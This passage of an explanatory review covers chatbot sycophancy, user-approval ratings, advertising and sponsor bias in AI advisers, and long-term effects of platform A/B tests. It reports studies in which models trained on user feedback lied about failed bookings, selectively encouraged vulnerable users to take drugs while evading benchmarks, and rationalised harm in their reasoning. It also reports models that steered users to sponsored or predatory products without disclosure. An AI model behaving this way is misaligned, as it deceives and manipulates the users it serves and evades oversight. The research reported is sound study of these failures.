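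Ratings from real use show the same pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, a project led by researchers at Anthropic, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. They looked for three ways a conversation might weaken users' control over their own lives. It could leave them with false beliefs, they could hand their moral judgements to Claude, or Claude could make personal decisions for them, for example by scripting their messages to a partner. A language model classified the conversations, and its classifications were usually close to those of human raters. The most common severe problem was a risk of false beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Milder problems were more frequent, particularly in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where about 8% showed a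 moderate or severe risk of some kind.

The researchers studied approval in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds than to the average conversation. Approval fell well below average when there were signs that users had actually acted on Claude's advice, or adopted its moral judgements, in ways that seemed to go against their own values, but it stayed above average when there were signs that they had come to believe something false.

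This is roughly what one would expect if people give low ratings only for harm they notice. Someone who gets a furious reply to a message Claude drafted knows the advice was bad, while someone who has adopted a conspiracy theory does not. Hindsight feedback, a rating given after the consequences are known, should therefore help more with harm that people notice than with harm they don't. But the result is partly due to the method, because the classifier recognised regretted actions by looking for phrases such as "it wasn't me", and people who write such things will naturally give low ratings.

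The comparison is also correlational. Users who seek validation might rate any answer generously, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more challenging reply. Most users never rate a conversation, and those who do may be unusual. Still, these conversations did not have lower ratings, which suggests that people didn't dislike this kind of advice when they got it.

### From approval to manipulation

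Five months before OpenAI's failed update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed what training on flawed approval can do to a chatbot. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose earlier safety training made it behave well in nearly all their scenarios. It talked to users simulated by other language models, which gave it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, collected new ones, and repeated this until ratings stopped rising.

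In one scenario, users asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure and gave poor ratings when the model admitted it. The model began to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of travelling. In another scenario, users described an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. They gave good ratings when the model supported them, and it soon began to do so. Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds of training, and larger models of up to 27 billion parameters developed it too.

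Most people would not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so the researchers repeated this scenario with only 2% of users giving such ratings. The model learned to identify these users from how they described themselves, and it encouraged them to take drugs while giving everyone else sensible advice. An operator who looked only at averages would miss this. The models often scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity than they had before tuning, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, any difference in scores disappeared.

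The obvious remedies only partly worked. Adding safety examples barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, though it improved the models' scores on the standard tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some scenarios, but in the booking scenario the trained model stopped lying and steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Reading the model's written reasoning wasn't a reliable safeguard either, because when the researchers let a trained model reason before it answered, it almost always justified harmful advice as being good for the user.

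Williams and colleagues' evidence is causal, but they measured simulated approval and the model's behaviour, not effects on real users' lives. They also designed the simulated users to reward bad advice and concede that one of their scenarios is unrealistic. Their experiments therefore show what happens if some users reward harmful advice. Cheng and colleagues' results make it plausible that many real users reward at least milder forms of it.

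Companies rarely train on raw ratings alone, and other signals can dilute their effect. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a type of reward model, that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get Claude to take over a user's judgement, generated up to 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to pick the best. Picking from more answers barely changed the share of picks that were disempowering. The raw thumbs ratings would suggest a worse result, but the preference model still did little to discourage such answers. The prompts were artificial, so the result may not hold for everyday conversations.

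### Are people worse off weeks later?

In the UK trial by Luettgau and colleagues, 75.6% of people who discussed a personal problem with a chatbot reported acting on its advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Much of the 75.6% may therefore reflect how readily people follow, or say they follow, any suggestion. Because participants were randomised, the difference of 16 percentage points can be attributed to discussing a personal problem, but only that difference.

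Besides reported behaviour, the trial measured well-being after two to three weeks and found no average difference between conditions. In every condition, between 6% and 8% of participants crossed the clinical threshold for depression or anxiety, so the average did not mask a group that had been badly hurt. Participants who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but the same was true of people who followed advice about hobbies. The comparison between people who followed advice and those who didn't is correlational, and people who are ready to make changes may both follow advice and feel better.

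The researchers did not vary how sycophantic the chatbot was, so this trial can't show what sycophancy does over time. They also filtered out potentially harmful messages, which would otherwise have reached 22 of the 2,302 participants. In the trial, one conversation with a fairly careful chatbot did no lasting harm on average. In an exploratory analysis, people followed advice more often when the chatbot had flattered them more, though overall sycophancy made no clear difference. If flattery does make people more likely to follow advice, it would make bad advice more dangerous, but only an experiment that varied the flattery could establish whether it has that effect.

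In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. They randomly assigned participants to a chatbot that remembered earlier sessions, one that knew their answers to a long questionnaire, or one that knew nothing about them. How competent and useful participants found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation, a pattern that one session could not have shown. However, only the personalisation was randomised, so changes over the five days could have other causes, such as participants growing used to the task. The study mostly measured attitudes and willingness to share information, not whether participants' relationships improved.

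Akbulut and colleagues also cite recent experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues in which repeated exposure to sycophantic advice lowered people's satisfaction with human interaction. These experiments are closer to the evidence needed because they link sycophancy itself to an effect that develops over time.

The longest of these trials lasted four weeks. It was a joint project of OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. They measured later outcomes, including loneliness, time with other people and emotional dependence on the chatbot.

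In the best-known result, people who used ChatGPT more were lonelier at the end of the study, spent less time with others and were more dependent on the chatbot. But participants chose how much to use it, and their average daily use ranged from about one to 28 minutes. Heavy use might make people lonelier by replacing human company, or lonely people might turn to the chatbot more. Both could be true, and loneliness and heavy use could make each other worse. Fang and colleagues note that earlier research found this pattern with loneliness and compulsive internet use.

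The researchers adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which rules out the simplest version of reverse causation, in which people who were already lonely used ChatGPT more throughout. But someone whose relationship ended in the second week could still have become lonelier and therefore talked to the chatbot more. Across all participants, loneliness fell slightly over the month and so did time spent with others, but there was no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

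The results of the randomised comparisons were less clear-cut than the correlation. People assigned the engaging voice used ChatGPT for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text, which an operator would count as a success. For a given amount of use, they also ended up less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. People assigned to personal topics were slightly lonelier than those with a free choice, but less dependent. These findings are less secure than they look because the voice and topic affected how long people talked, so adjusting for time spent can bring back the kind of bias that randomisation removes.

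The result about heavy users led OpenAI's safety researchers to suggest that ChatGPT prompt people to take a break during very long sessions. According to three employees, some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not pursue the idea until months later, after news of how badly some users had been affected. The doubts about causation were reasonable but a poor reason to shelve the idea. A break reminder is a small change, and OpenAI could have tested whether using the chatbot less made heavy users less lonely by showing the reminder to a random half of them and following both halves for a few months.

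## What changes when the adviser earns money from its recommendations?

The ratings that helped make GPT-4o sycophantic came from the people it was advising, but an operator that earns money from its recommendations has a reason to prefer certain answers regardless of what users think of them. The operator also sees a sale within minutes, while the buyer may take months to regret it or may never learn that something else would have suited them better. Both the operator's interests and the delay therefore favor recommendations that sell, even when they don't serve the buyer well.

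Money can influence advice in several ways. The most familiar is placement, where a sponsor pays for its product to appear, or to appear first. An adviser can also praise the sponsor's product and dwell on the drawbacks of its rivals, or ask questions that bring out a user's need for what the sponsor sells. If an AI agent makes the purchase itself, a bias towards the sponsor can lead to a sale without the user comparing the options.

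Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, define commercial influence in a way that covers all of these routes:

$$P(x \mid do(\pi), u, c) - P(x \mid do(\varnothing), u, c)$$

The first term is the probability that the adviser recommends product $x$, or that the user selects it, under an intervention $\pi$ in the advice. The second is the same probability without the intervention. The user's preferences are $u$ and their situation is $c$. The difference between the two terms is a treatment effect, meaning the change in the outcome that the intervention causes. The effect needn't be harmful, since the sponsor's product may be the best one. But a user sees only one version of the answer, so they can't compare the two. Shoppers can skip an advertisement, but they can't discount a warning about a rival's battery life if they don't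 know a sponsor's money prompted it.

### Advertising in chatbots in late 2026

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 21 October it was offering them in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The ads are labelled and appear below answers for adults on the free and low-cost Go plans. OpenAI matches them to the topic of the conversation and to past chats, and keeps them away from topics such as health and politics, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

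OpenAI promises that ads do not influence answers. It states on its help pages that ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers cannot "shape, rank, or alter" what the model writes. Awan, who leads OpenAI's advertising work, told Search Engine Land that the model has no information about whether an ad is present unless the user asks about it.

Other companies have made different choices. By May 2026, according to Qiu and Mei's survey of official documents, Microsoft was placing ads below Copilot's answers, and Google was placing them above, below and, in some countries, inside the AI summaries in its search results. Meta was using people's conversations with its AI to personalise ads across its platforms. Perplexity let Americans buy products within its service but said that advertisers could not pay to have their products included. Anthropic promised to keep Claude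 free of ads and paid product placements. In January, Google said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app, as Goldman (2026) reported in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*. Researchers have designed auctions in which advertisers bid to influence the text of an answer, but Qiu and Mei found no public record of a company running one.

The boundary is less clear in Sponsored Agents, a format that OpenAI announced in September 2026. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes a test in which users who click an ad can talk to a chatbot sponsored by a business. Users choose to click, but they are then talking to an adviser whose sponsor has something to sell.

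OpenAI's evidence that ads have not damaged trust comes from early measurements. On 26 March, less than seven weeks after the ads launched, the company reported no effect on its trust metrics and said users dismissed few ads. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported in August that the company's trust measures had stayed strong. OpenAI did not explain in either statement how it measures trust, and trust may take much longer than seven weeks to change.

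### An experiment with sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested what happens when the adviser does the selling. They asked 2,012 regular ebook readers in the United States to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Some used a search engine, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, or the Chinese models Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2. The researchers marked a random fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so readers unaffected by the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

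There were five conditions. The detection score in the table is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

| Condition | Treatment of sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, placement | Top of the results, no label | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, placement | First in the list, neutral description | 26.8% | 3.6% |
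| Chat, persuasion | Model told to steer users towards them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, labelled persuasion | The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, hidden persuasion | Model told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Switching from search to chat made little difference by itself, and chance could explain the 4.4-percentage-point gap between the two placement conditions. The rate more than doubled when the models were instructed to persuade. All five models followed the instruction, with no significant differences between them. ChatGPT's ads are separate from its answers, which makes them more like the placement conditions. The 61.2% figure is therefore a poor estimate of those ads' current effect, but it suggests how much an operator could gain by ending that separation.

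The models used superlatives for the sponsored books and linked them to the reader's tastes, while giving the alternatives caveats or flat, brief descriptions. They rarely made up facts, and did so only slightly more often about sponsored books than about others. Participants were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model had played down the others. This result is correlational, because each model chose its tactics in response to the conversation. Still, it suggests that checking an adviser's claims for accuracy would miss much of the persuasion.

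Whether the participants were worse off is less clear. After choosing a book, they could keep it or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between conditions. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. In the three persuasion conditions, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had first kept it. If the chatbot had persuaded people to choose books they didn't want, far more should have taken the money.

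The study's design probably made persuasion less harmful than it could be elsewhere. In the chat conditions, each search returned the five books that best matched the request, and one of these, chosen at random, was sponsored. The sponsored book would often have suited the reader about as well as the one it displaced. People would lack that safeguard if an operator steered them towards whichever product paid the highest commission. Salvi and colleagues also tested only books, which are cheap, and only in a single session.

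People in the chat conditions were more satisfied with the experience than those who used search, but they were no more confident that the book was a good fit and no more likely to expect to read it within a month. An operator that compared the persuasive chatbot with the search engine would see higher satisfaction and nearly three times as many sponsored choices with the chatbot. Both results would favor launching it, but neither would show whether people had found better books. Nobody checked later whether participants read or liked their books, which is the outcome that matters to a reader.

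### Models that favour a sponsor

The models in the book experiment were told to persuade, but a weaker hint can be enough to make a model favor a sponsored product. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues told 23 models that they were booking assistants for a travel site that had sponsorship agreements with certain airlines. A user wanted to fly to Mumbai and could take a sponsored flight for $1,200–1,500 or a comparable unsponsored flight for $500–700. Most of the models recommended the sponsored flight.

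*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the earlier study with ten open-weight models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The open-weight models recommended the expensive flight an average of 47% of the time (range 17% to 81%), and the two OpenAI models did so 53% of the time. Even when the user asked to book the cheaper flight by name, the open-weight models brought up the sponsored one in 42% of trials, and in 72% of those cases they did not clearly disclose the sponsorship.

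The exact rates depend on the method. Maier and colleagues first measured one sponsored rate at 4.7%, because the model judging the answers ran out of space and returned "unclear" every time. GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in 45% of their trials, while the original results imply about 71%, perhaps because OpenAI had updated the model in between. Many of the twelve models are small or old. The replication makes it hard to dismiss the effect as a quirk of one study, but it doesn't show how often today's best models would behave this way.

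Users could easily protect themselves by asking for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation. This short request cut the rate of sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% for the open-weight models and from 53% to zero for the OpenAI models. So the models could compare the flights well, and the hint about sponsorship had changed only which one they recommended. But few shoppers will think to ask for a table unless they already suspect a bias.

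Harmful products are a harder problem. In another test, the models were instructed to promote three sponsors, all payday lenders, and the user described being in financial distress. The open-weight models promoted payday loans in 95.8% of replies, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200. Maier and colleagues counted any mention of the lenders or of payday loans as promotion, even a warning. They estimate that this inflated the rate by less than 2%, but they checked only 30 replies, too few to establish a figure that low. The rate would be alarming even if it were somewhat lower. A desperate borrower may have no other option to compare with a payday loan, and Maier and colleagues conclude that neither better-informed users nor price-comparison sites would solve this problem. That leaves it to the models' safety training.

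### Steering through questions

An adviser can also favour a sponsor before it recommends anything. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) gives an example with two pairs of headphones. Pair A scores 9 out of 10 on one quality and 4 on comfort, while Pair B scores 4 and 10. They have the same battery life and cost about the same.

Suppose the sponsor makes pair B, and the assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. A shopper who cares most about comfort will answer "comfort". A shopper who cares most about pair A's strong point will also answer "comfort", because the question leaves that feature out. An honest recommender that sees only this answer suggests pair B to both. On Li's scale, pair B is worth 0.80 to the first shopper and pair A is worth 0.53. For the second shopper, pair B is worth only 0.52 and pair A is worth 0.76.

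Li tested this with simulated shoppers in 40 cases. One language model asked each shopper a question, and a separate recommender, which didn't know who the sponsor was, then chose a product. With neutral questions, the recommender chose the sponsored product 40% of the time. The rate stayed at 40% when Li told the questioner that the platform would benefit from a sale but that the questioner should remain helpful. It rose to 70% only when Li told the questioner to ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out the rival's. This targeted question made the outcome worse in 12 cases and better in none.

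Li's experiment shows that a recommendation can follow from everything in the conversation and still be wrong for the user. An AI judge found all 20 of the targeted answers it examined consistent with the visible evidence, but a separate check on whether the question had covered the main trade-off flagged all 20. The experiment doesn't show that real shopping assistants ask slanted questions. As Li acknowledges, the shoppers' preferences were invented, every product category used the same simple template, and only an explicit order to mislead did any damage.

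### Instructed to sell or trained to sell

In all of these experiments, the commercial motive came from the model's instructions. A model could also acquire one through training if sales are part of its reward signal. An auditor with access to the system prompt can read an instruction to favour a sponsor, but a learned tendency wouldn't appear there, and the operator may not know about it either.

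Li's results suggest how this could happen. Telling the model that a sale would benefit the platform did not change the outcome. But if the operator tried many questions and rewarded those that led to a sponsored sale, the slanted question would be rewarded in 70% of cases and the neutral question in only 40%. Training would favour the slanted question even though nobody had asked for it. A reward for sponsored sales might similarly teach a model to play down the alternatives.

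The evidence that this happens in practice is indirect, because none of these sponsorship experiments trained a model on sales. Jiang and colleagues did train a model on clicks, but it wrote Facebook advertisements, which readers don't mistake for impartial advice. Williams and colleagues found that chatbots trained on simulated users' approval learned manipulative tactics without being instructed to manipulate. A strong enough reward for sales would probably have similar effects, but it is still unclear how strong it would have to be or how well other reward signals would counteract it.

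Commercial results already guide the part of ChatGPT that handles ads. OpenAI says that by August 2026, advertisers in most campaigns paid for clicks or used bidding optimised for outcomes. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains that a language model trained to nominate ads also helps choose which ones to show. If ads are separate from answer generation as OpenAI describes, none of this affects the answers.

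Revenue could still influence the answers through the choice of which model to launch. Suppose one of two versions of a chatbot turns slightly more conversations towards shopping. It will show more ads and earn more, even though no advertiser has influenced its answers and the model has no information about ads. An operator that counted revenue in its A/B tests would tend to pick that version. Keeping the ad system separate from the model doesn't prevent this. OpenAI also promised not to optimise for time spent or revenue at the expense of users' experience, Search Engine Land reported in January. That promise is more relevant, but outsiders would find it much harder to check than the position of an ad on the screen.

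### Does disclosure protect users?

Telling people when an adviser has something to sell may reduce its influence a little. In the book experiment, 55.5% of people chose a sponsored book when the chatbot carried a warning and prominent labels, compared with 61.2% when it did not. The difference was not statistically significant, and the margin of error runs from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of one. The comparison is also less secure than one within a single experiment, because the researchers ran the labelled condition about two weeks after the unlabelled one, with newly recruited participants. Even a fall of about 12 points would leave the labelled chatbot far more persuasive than plain placement.

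Labels probably have so little effect because they don't remove the persuasion. The chatbot still praised the sponsored books and hedged about the others, and it sometimes presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality. Asking for a comparison table, by contrast, changed what the model wrote.

Disclosure can work better when users can choose another adviser. It helped in Erlei's market games, where consumers who disliked the objective an expert had given its AI could pick a different expert. Participants in Salvi and colleagues' study had only one chatbot. A notice that an assistant earns commission may therefore help more when users see it before choosing an assistant than when it appears next to each recommended product.

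A label doesn't help users who don't read it, and a user who has delegated the whole purchase to an AI system may see only the receipt. By May 2026, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Perplexity had all introduced tools for buying through an AI system. Qiu and Mei cite experiments by Allouah and colleagues in which shopping agents favoured products in certain positions and those with the platform's endorsement. Sellers could also gain market share by rewriting their product descriptions.

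Salvi and colleagues suggest stronger measures, including mandatory separation of recommendations from commercial goals and independent audits of system prompts and model behaviour. Outside audits are possible but laborious. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) put 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT and Google's AI products three times each. ChatGPT stated a personal preference, such as "my pick", in 79% of the answers that recommended a product, compared with 7% for Gemini, but the products it recommended often changed when the researchers repeated a question. They also found that the developer version of ChatGPT, which is easier to audit, shared only 12% of its cited websites with the consumer version. They did not test whether advertisers got better treatment. To test this, an auditor would have to ask the consumer version the same questions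 many times before and after advertisers' campaigns began, and compare the answers about their products.

Such audits now have some legal backing in Europe. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a Very Large Online Search Engine under the EU's Digital Services Act. As Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain, OpenAI must therefore address systemic risks, including risks to online shoppers, undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data. Authorities also enforce general consumer law against misleading advertising, under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive in the EU and the Federal Trade Commission Act in the United States. These laws mainly target deception and don't impose the duty of loyalty that a lawyer owes a client. A chatbot may well comply if it discloses its sponsor and describes the sponsored product truthfully, even if it recommends a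 better product only weakly.

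## How often do short-term and long-term results disagree?

Operators usually decide whether to launch a new version after testing it for a week or two. This works badly if there are many sign reversals, in which a change looks good early and proves bad later, or the reverse. Most of the evidence on how often this happens comes from social media feeds, search engines and advertising, because companies have been running large experiments on these for much longer than on chatbots.

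### What the platforms report

Sigerson and colleagues published the broadest account in August 2026, after their workshop of platform experts. Most participants did not think sign reversals were a common problem. They suspected that published research overstates how often reversals happen, since a reversal makes a more interesting paper than a result that holds up.

They named three exceptions to the agreement between short-term and long-term results. The effects of changing the quality or relevance of content sometimes reverse over time. Aggressive monetisation in games can also reverse, raising revenue until players leave. Certain pricing tests can mislead too. At Airbnb, a short test can mistake a gain for a loss, or a loss for a gain, because of a distortion linked to how far ahead guests book.

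Some published evidence supports the experts' view. Google has found that the early effect usually has the same sign as the long-term effect, and in a Netflix study of 200 tests, waiting longer rarely changed the decision. Sigerson and colleagues quote Microsoft researchers who "could not find a single experiment" in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. But the original statement, in Kohavi, Deng and colleagues' *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2012), covers only reversals that happen because users are curious about a new feature or need time to get used to it.

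Many apparent reversals are noise. Kohavi and colleagues calculate that if a change has no effect, the first day's result still has a 67% chance of falling outside the range that would contain 95% of three-week results. As more data comes in, the running average drifts back towards zero. If the early result was negative, an engineer may think this drift shows users warming to the change.

The size of an effect changes much more often than its sign. When Pinterest tested badges, the increase in daily users shrank from 7% to 2.5%. When YouTube diversified its recommendations, the increase in daily viewers kept growing during a test of more than four months. In an experiment at the music service Pandora, the effects of showing more advertisements were still changing after two months.

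The workshop's participants reported that on social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If it approaches that size along an exponential curve, a seven-day test captures only about 15% of it:

$$1 - 2^{-7/30} \approx 0.15$$

Suppose a change immediately raises revenue per user by 1% but eventually reduces the number of daily users by 2%. After a week, the number of users has fallen by only 0.3%, so total revenue is up 0.7%, but in the long run it is down 1%. The effect on total revenue changes sign, although neither underlying effect does, because users leave gradually.

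Checking both short-term results and a forecast of long-term engagement may still miss a loss of value. Simionato, Gui and Wang (2026) point out in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference* that a change can look good in the short term and neutral in the long term, yet reduce total value because users have left. They therefore separately estimate how users' remaining lifetime value changes.

### When early results mislead

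The best-known reversals involve the quality of what users see. Two of the cases below come from an earlier industry workshop that Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) describe in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. Sigerson and colleagues report the notification test, and Microsoft researchers published the Bing experiment.

| Change | Early result | Longer-term result |
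|---|---|---|
| Facebook sends only relevant notifications | Time spent falls | After a year, time spent is higher than in the control group |
| Facebook gives some users weaker quality filters | After a month, they see about 0.4% more posts | After two years, they are less active overall |
| YouTube ranks "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | After three weeks, watch time is down 0.5% | After three months, watch time has recovered and is higher than in the holdout |
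| Bing shows some users worse search results | On the first day, queries per session are up more than 2% | Over 47 days, users are active on 0.3% fewer days |

In the Facebook filter test, switching off the filters against clickbait and pages stuffed with ads made the most difference. Clickbait probably gets clicks in the short term by misleading people about what is on the page, and people slowly learn not to trust the feed. The published accounts don't report how much activity later fell. Facebook must also have made many other changes over the two years, and Sigerson and colleagues warn that such long comparisons often test a series of changes instead of a single one.

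Sending fewer notifications doesn't always reduce engagement, even temporarily. Instagram began to send notifications only when they were likely to change what the user did. It sent far fewer and saw no decline in engagement, according to Meta (2022). Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) describes a later system that cut daily volume again and raised the click-through rate. The higher rate is weaker evidence of a benefit than it sounds, because removing the least interesting notifications raises the share that people click even if nobody clicks more.

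The Bing experiment is the most carefully documented of the four. From January to March 2011, Song, Shi and Fu (2013) gave half of 2.2 million users an older, less accurate ranking system, as they report in *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*. For example, a search for "yahoo email" put Yahoo's home page first instead of its email service. Users had to rephrase their queries more often, so queries per session rose at once. Sessions per user rose for three days and then declined, but the difference became statistically significant only after almost two weeks, so the three-day rise may have been chance. The increase in queries was real, and an operator that counted queries as a sign of success would have preferred the worse search engine.

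Kohavi and colleagues describe a bug that made Bing's search results very poor. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people searched again and clicked on advertisements that had become useful compared with the search results. They expected such users to drift to competitors but did not measure this for that bug. Three months after a different bug, the affected users had still not fully returned to their earlier levels of use. Bing made sessions per user its main measure of success, reasoning that satisfied people come back.

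In the bug, queries and revenue were misleading from the first day, without needing to change sign later. A company whose metrics rarely change sign can therefore still have launched many harmful changes because it watched the wrong metric. YouTube improved its choice of metric in 2012, when it stopped ranking by clicks alone and added watch time. Cunningham and colleagues report that clicks fell in the short term but retention rose in the long term.

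Short-term tests can also favor aggressive selling that does harm later. Greg Linden (glinden, 2012) recalls that pop-up advertisements won A/B tests at Amazon. The company kept them for months, until it could show that they were hurting customers' happiness and its own revenue.

### How Google measured what users learn

Google wanted to know whether people who see poor ads learn to ignore ads in general, and whether good ads have the opposite effect. A long A/B test can't measure this by itself, because its results combine what users have learned with the immediate effect of the version they see today. The immediate effect also changes with the season and with other updates, often by more than the learned effect.

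Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain the solution in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. Let $Y$ be the number of advertisements clicked per 100 searches. Its first subscript is the version users see today, and its second is the version they have been seeing for months. If A is the old version and B is the new one, then the full effect of B splits into two parts:

$$Y_{BB} - Y_{AA} = \underbrace{(Y_{BA} - Y_{AA})}_{\text{immediate}} + \underbrace{(Y_{BB} - Y_{BA})}_{\text{learned}}$$

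To measure the learned part, Google compared two groups. One saw B for the whole experiment. The other was a new group drawn at random each day from a very large pool of people who normally saw A, and it saw B for that day only. Because both groups saw B that day, any difference in their behaviour had to come from their past experience.

Suppose that version B shows more advertisements than version A. In this invented example, users click 20 advertisements per 100 searches under A, users new to B click 26, and those who have had B for three months click 19. The immediate effect is a gain of 6 and the learned effect is a loss of 7, so the extra advertisements eventually reduce clicks by 1 per 100 searches. A one-week test would mostly measure the gain.

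Google could also wait until the experiment ended and then show both groups the old version. Any remaining difference would again come from what users had learned, but this comparison gives no results until the end, and each study took about three months.

Google identified people by cookies, small files stored in their browsers, so its long-term groups contained only people who hadn't deleted theirs. Hohnhold and colleagues doubt that this explains the results, because the quality of the advertisements predicted how users' behaviour would change, and there is no obvious reason why cookie deletion would produce that pattern. People became more willing to click after seeing relevant advertisements that led to good pages, and less willing after seeing poor ones. Google gave more weight to quality in its advertising auction in 2011. It later cut the number of advertisements on phones by about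 half over two years, which it says was good for both users and the business.

LinkedIn used the same design in an experiment that varied the gap between advertisements for about three months, reported in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019). Showing more advertisements raised revenue in both the short and the long term. Members did learn to click less, but this effect was much smaller than the immediate gain. It was still growing when the results were collected, so the balance could have shifted later. Even so, Google's experience doesn't show that companies in general would make more money by showing fewer advertisements.

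### Does long-term profit protect users?

Cases like Google's have led to the reassuring argument that if treating users badly eventually costs an operator money, an operator that looks far enough ahead will treat them well out of self-interest. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, conclude that focusing on user satisfaction makes business sense. Linden, writing as glinden (2022) in *Focus on the Long-term*, goes further and infers from Google's work that most websites show more advertisements than would maximise their long-term profits.

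The argument is strongest where users notice bad treatment and can do something about it. Someone who clicks on a misleading advertisement finds out within seconds and can easily ignore the next one. The Bing experiment also shows how much noticing matters. Many users of the worse version never saw an obviously bad page, because the top few results for their searches were unchanged. Across all users, active days fell by only 0.3%. But among people who had run into one of about 450 badly degraded searches, Song and colleagues found that sessions dropped by 5% within days and by as much as 20% later.

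Even so, the overall penalty was small, although Microsoft had deliberately made the search engine worse. If the worse version had earned just 0.4% more per active day, it would have been more profitable over those 47 days. People also didn't abandon it at a higher rate. But those who had seen bad results came back less often and increasingly used Bing for easy tasks, such as finding a website they already knew.

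Some users can't easily leave. An employee may have to use the chatbot their company has chosen, and a person whose friends are all on one social network loses touch with them by quitting. Habit can also keep people opening an app for a while after it stops being useful. In these cases, a longer test mainly measures how much users will put up with.

A feature can also increase long-term activity even though users have mixed feelings about it. Facebook and Instagram tried replacing their ranked feeds with roughly chronological ones in 2020. Over the next three months, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, according to Cunningham and colleagues. By this measure, ranking by predicted engagement is a clear long-term success. But according to an internal Facebook presentation from 2018, reported by Gizmodo, ranking increased use while making the overall experience worse. Mark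 Zuckerberg wrote the same year that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

This doesn't prove that ranked feeds harm people. Facebook's chronological feed raised the share of views that went to untrustworthy sources by 70%, probably because the ranked feed also filtered for quality. A company can't determine whether ranked feeds harm people by measuring time spent, even for years.

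Companies have tried to measure users' own outcomes, with little success. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare a major ranking change with a six-month holdout and found no difference in general well-being. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. An effect that small is hard to detect, and the average could hide a larger effect on a minority. For example, a 1% average change might be a 10% change for a tenth of users. The reassuring argument therefore rests almost entirely on evidence that good treatment is profitable in particular cases. Few tests have examined whether the most profitable version was also the best one for users.

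### How much weight can the evidence bear?

Nobody knows how often sign reversals happen, because companies seldom run the tests that would reveal them. Kohavi and colleagues see little value in extending a test that is significantly negative after a couple of weeks. That is sensible when a company has many other ideas to try, but following this advice might have led YouTube to drop its demotion of tabloid-style videos at three weeks, when watch time was down but about to recover.

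Sigerson and colleagues say that teams also tend to stop tests with very large effects in either direction and reserve long tests for the most important changes. The changes that companies follow for months are therefore an unusual sample, with few obviously bad ones. Short tests also overrepresent the most active users. At LinkedIn, the behaviour of less active members changed most over time.

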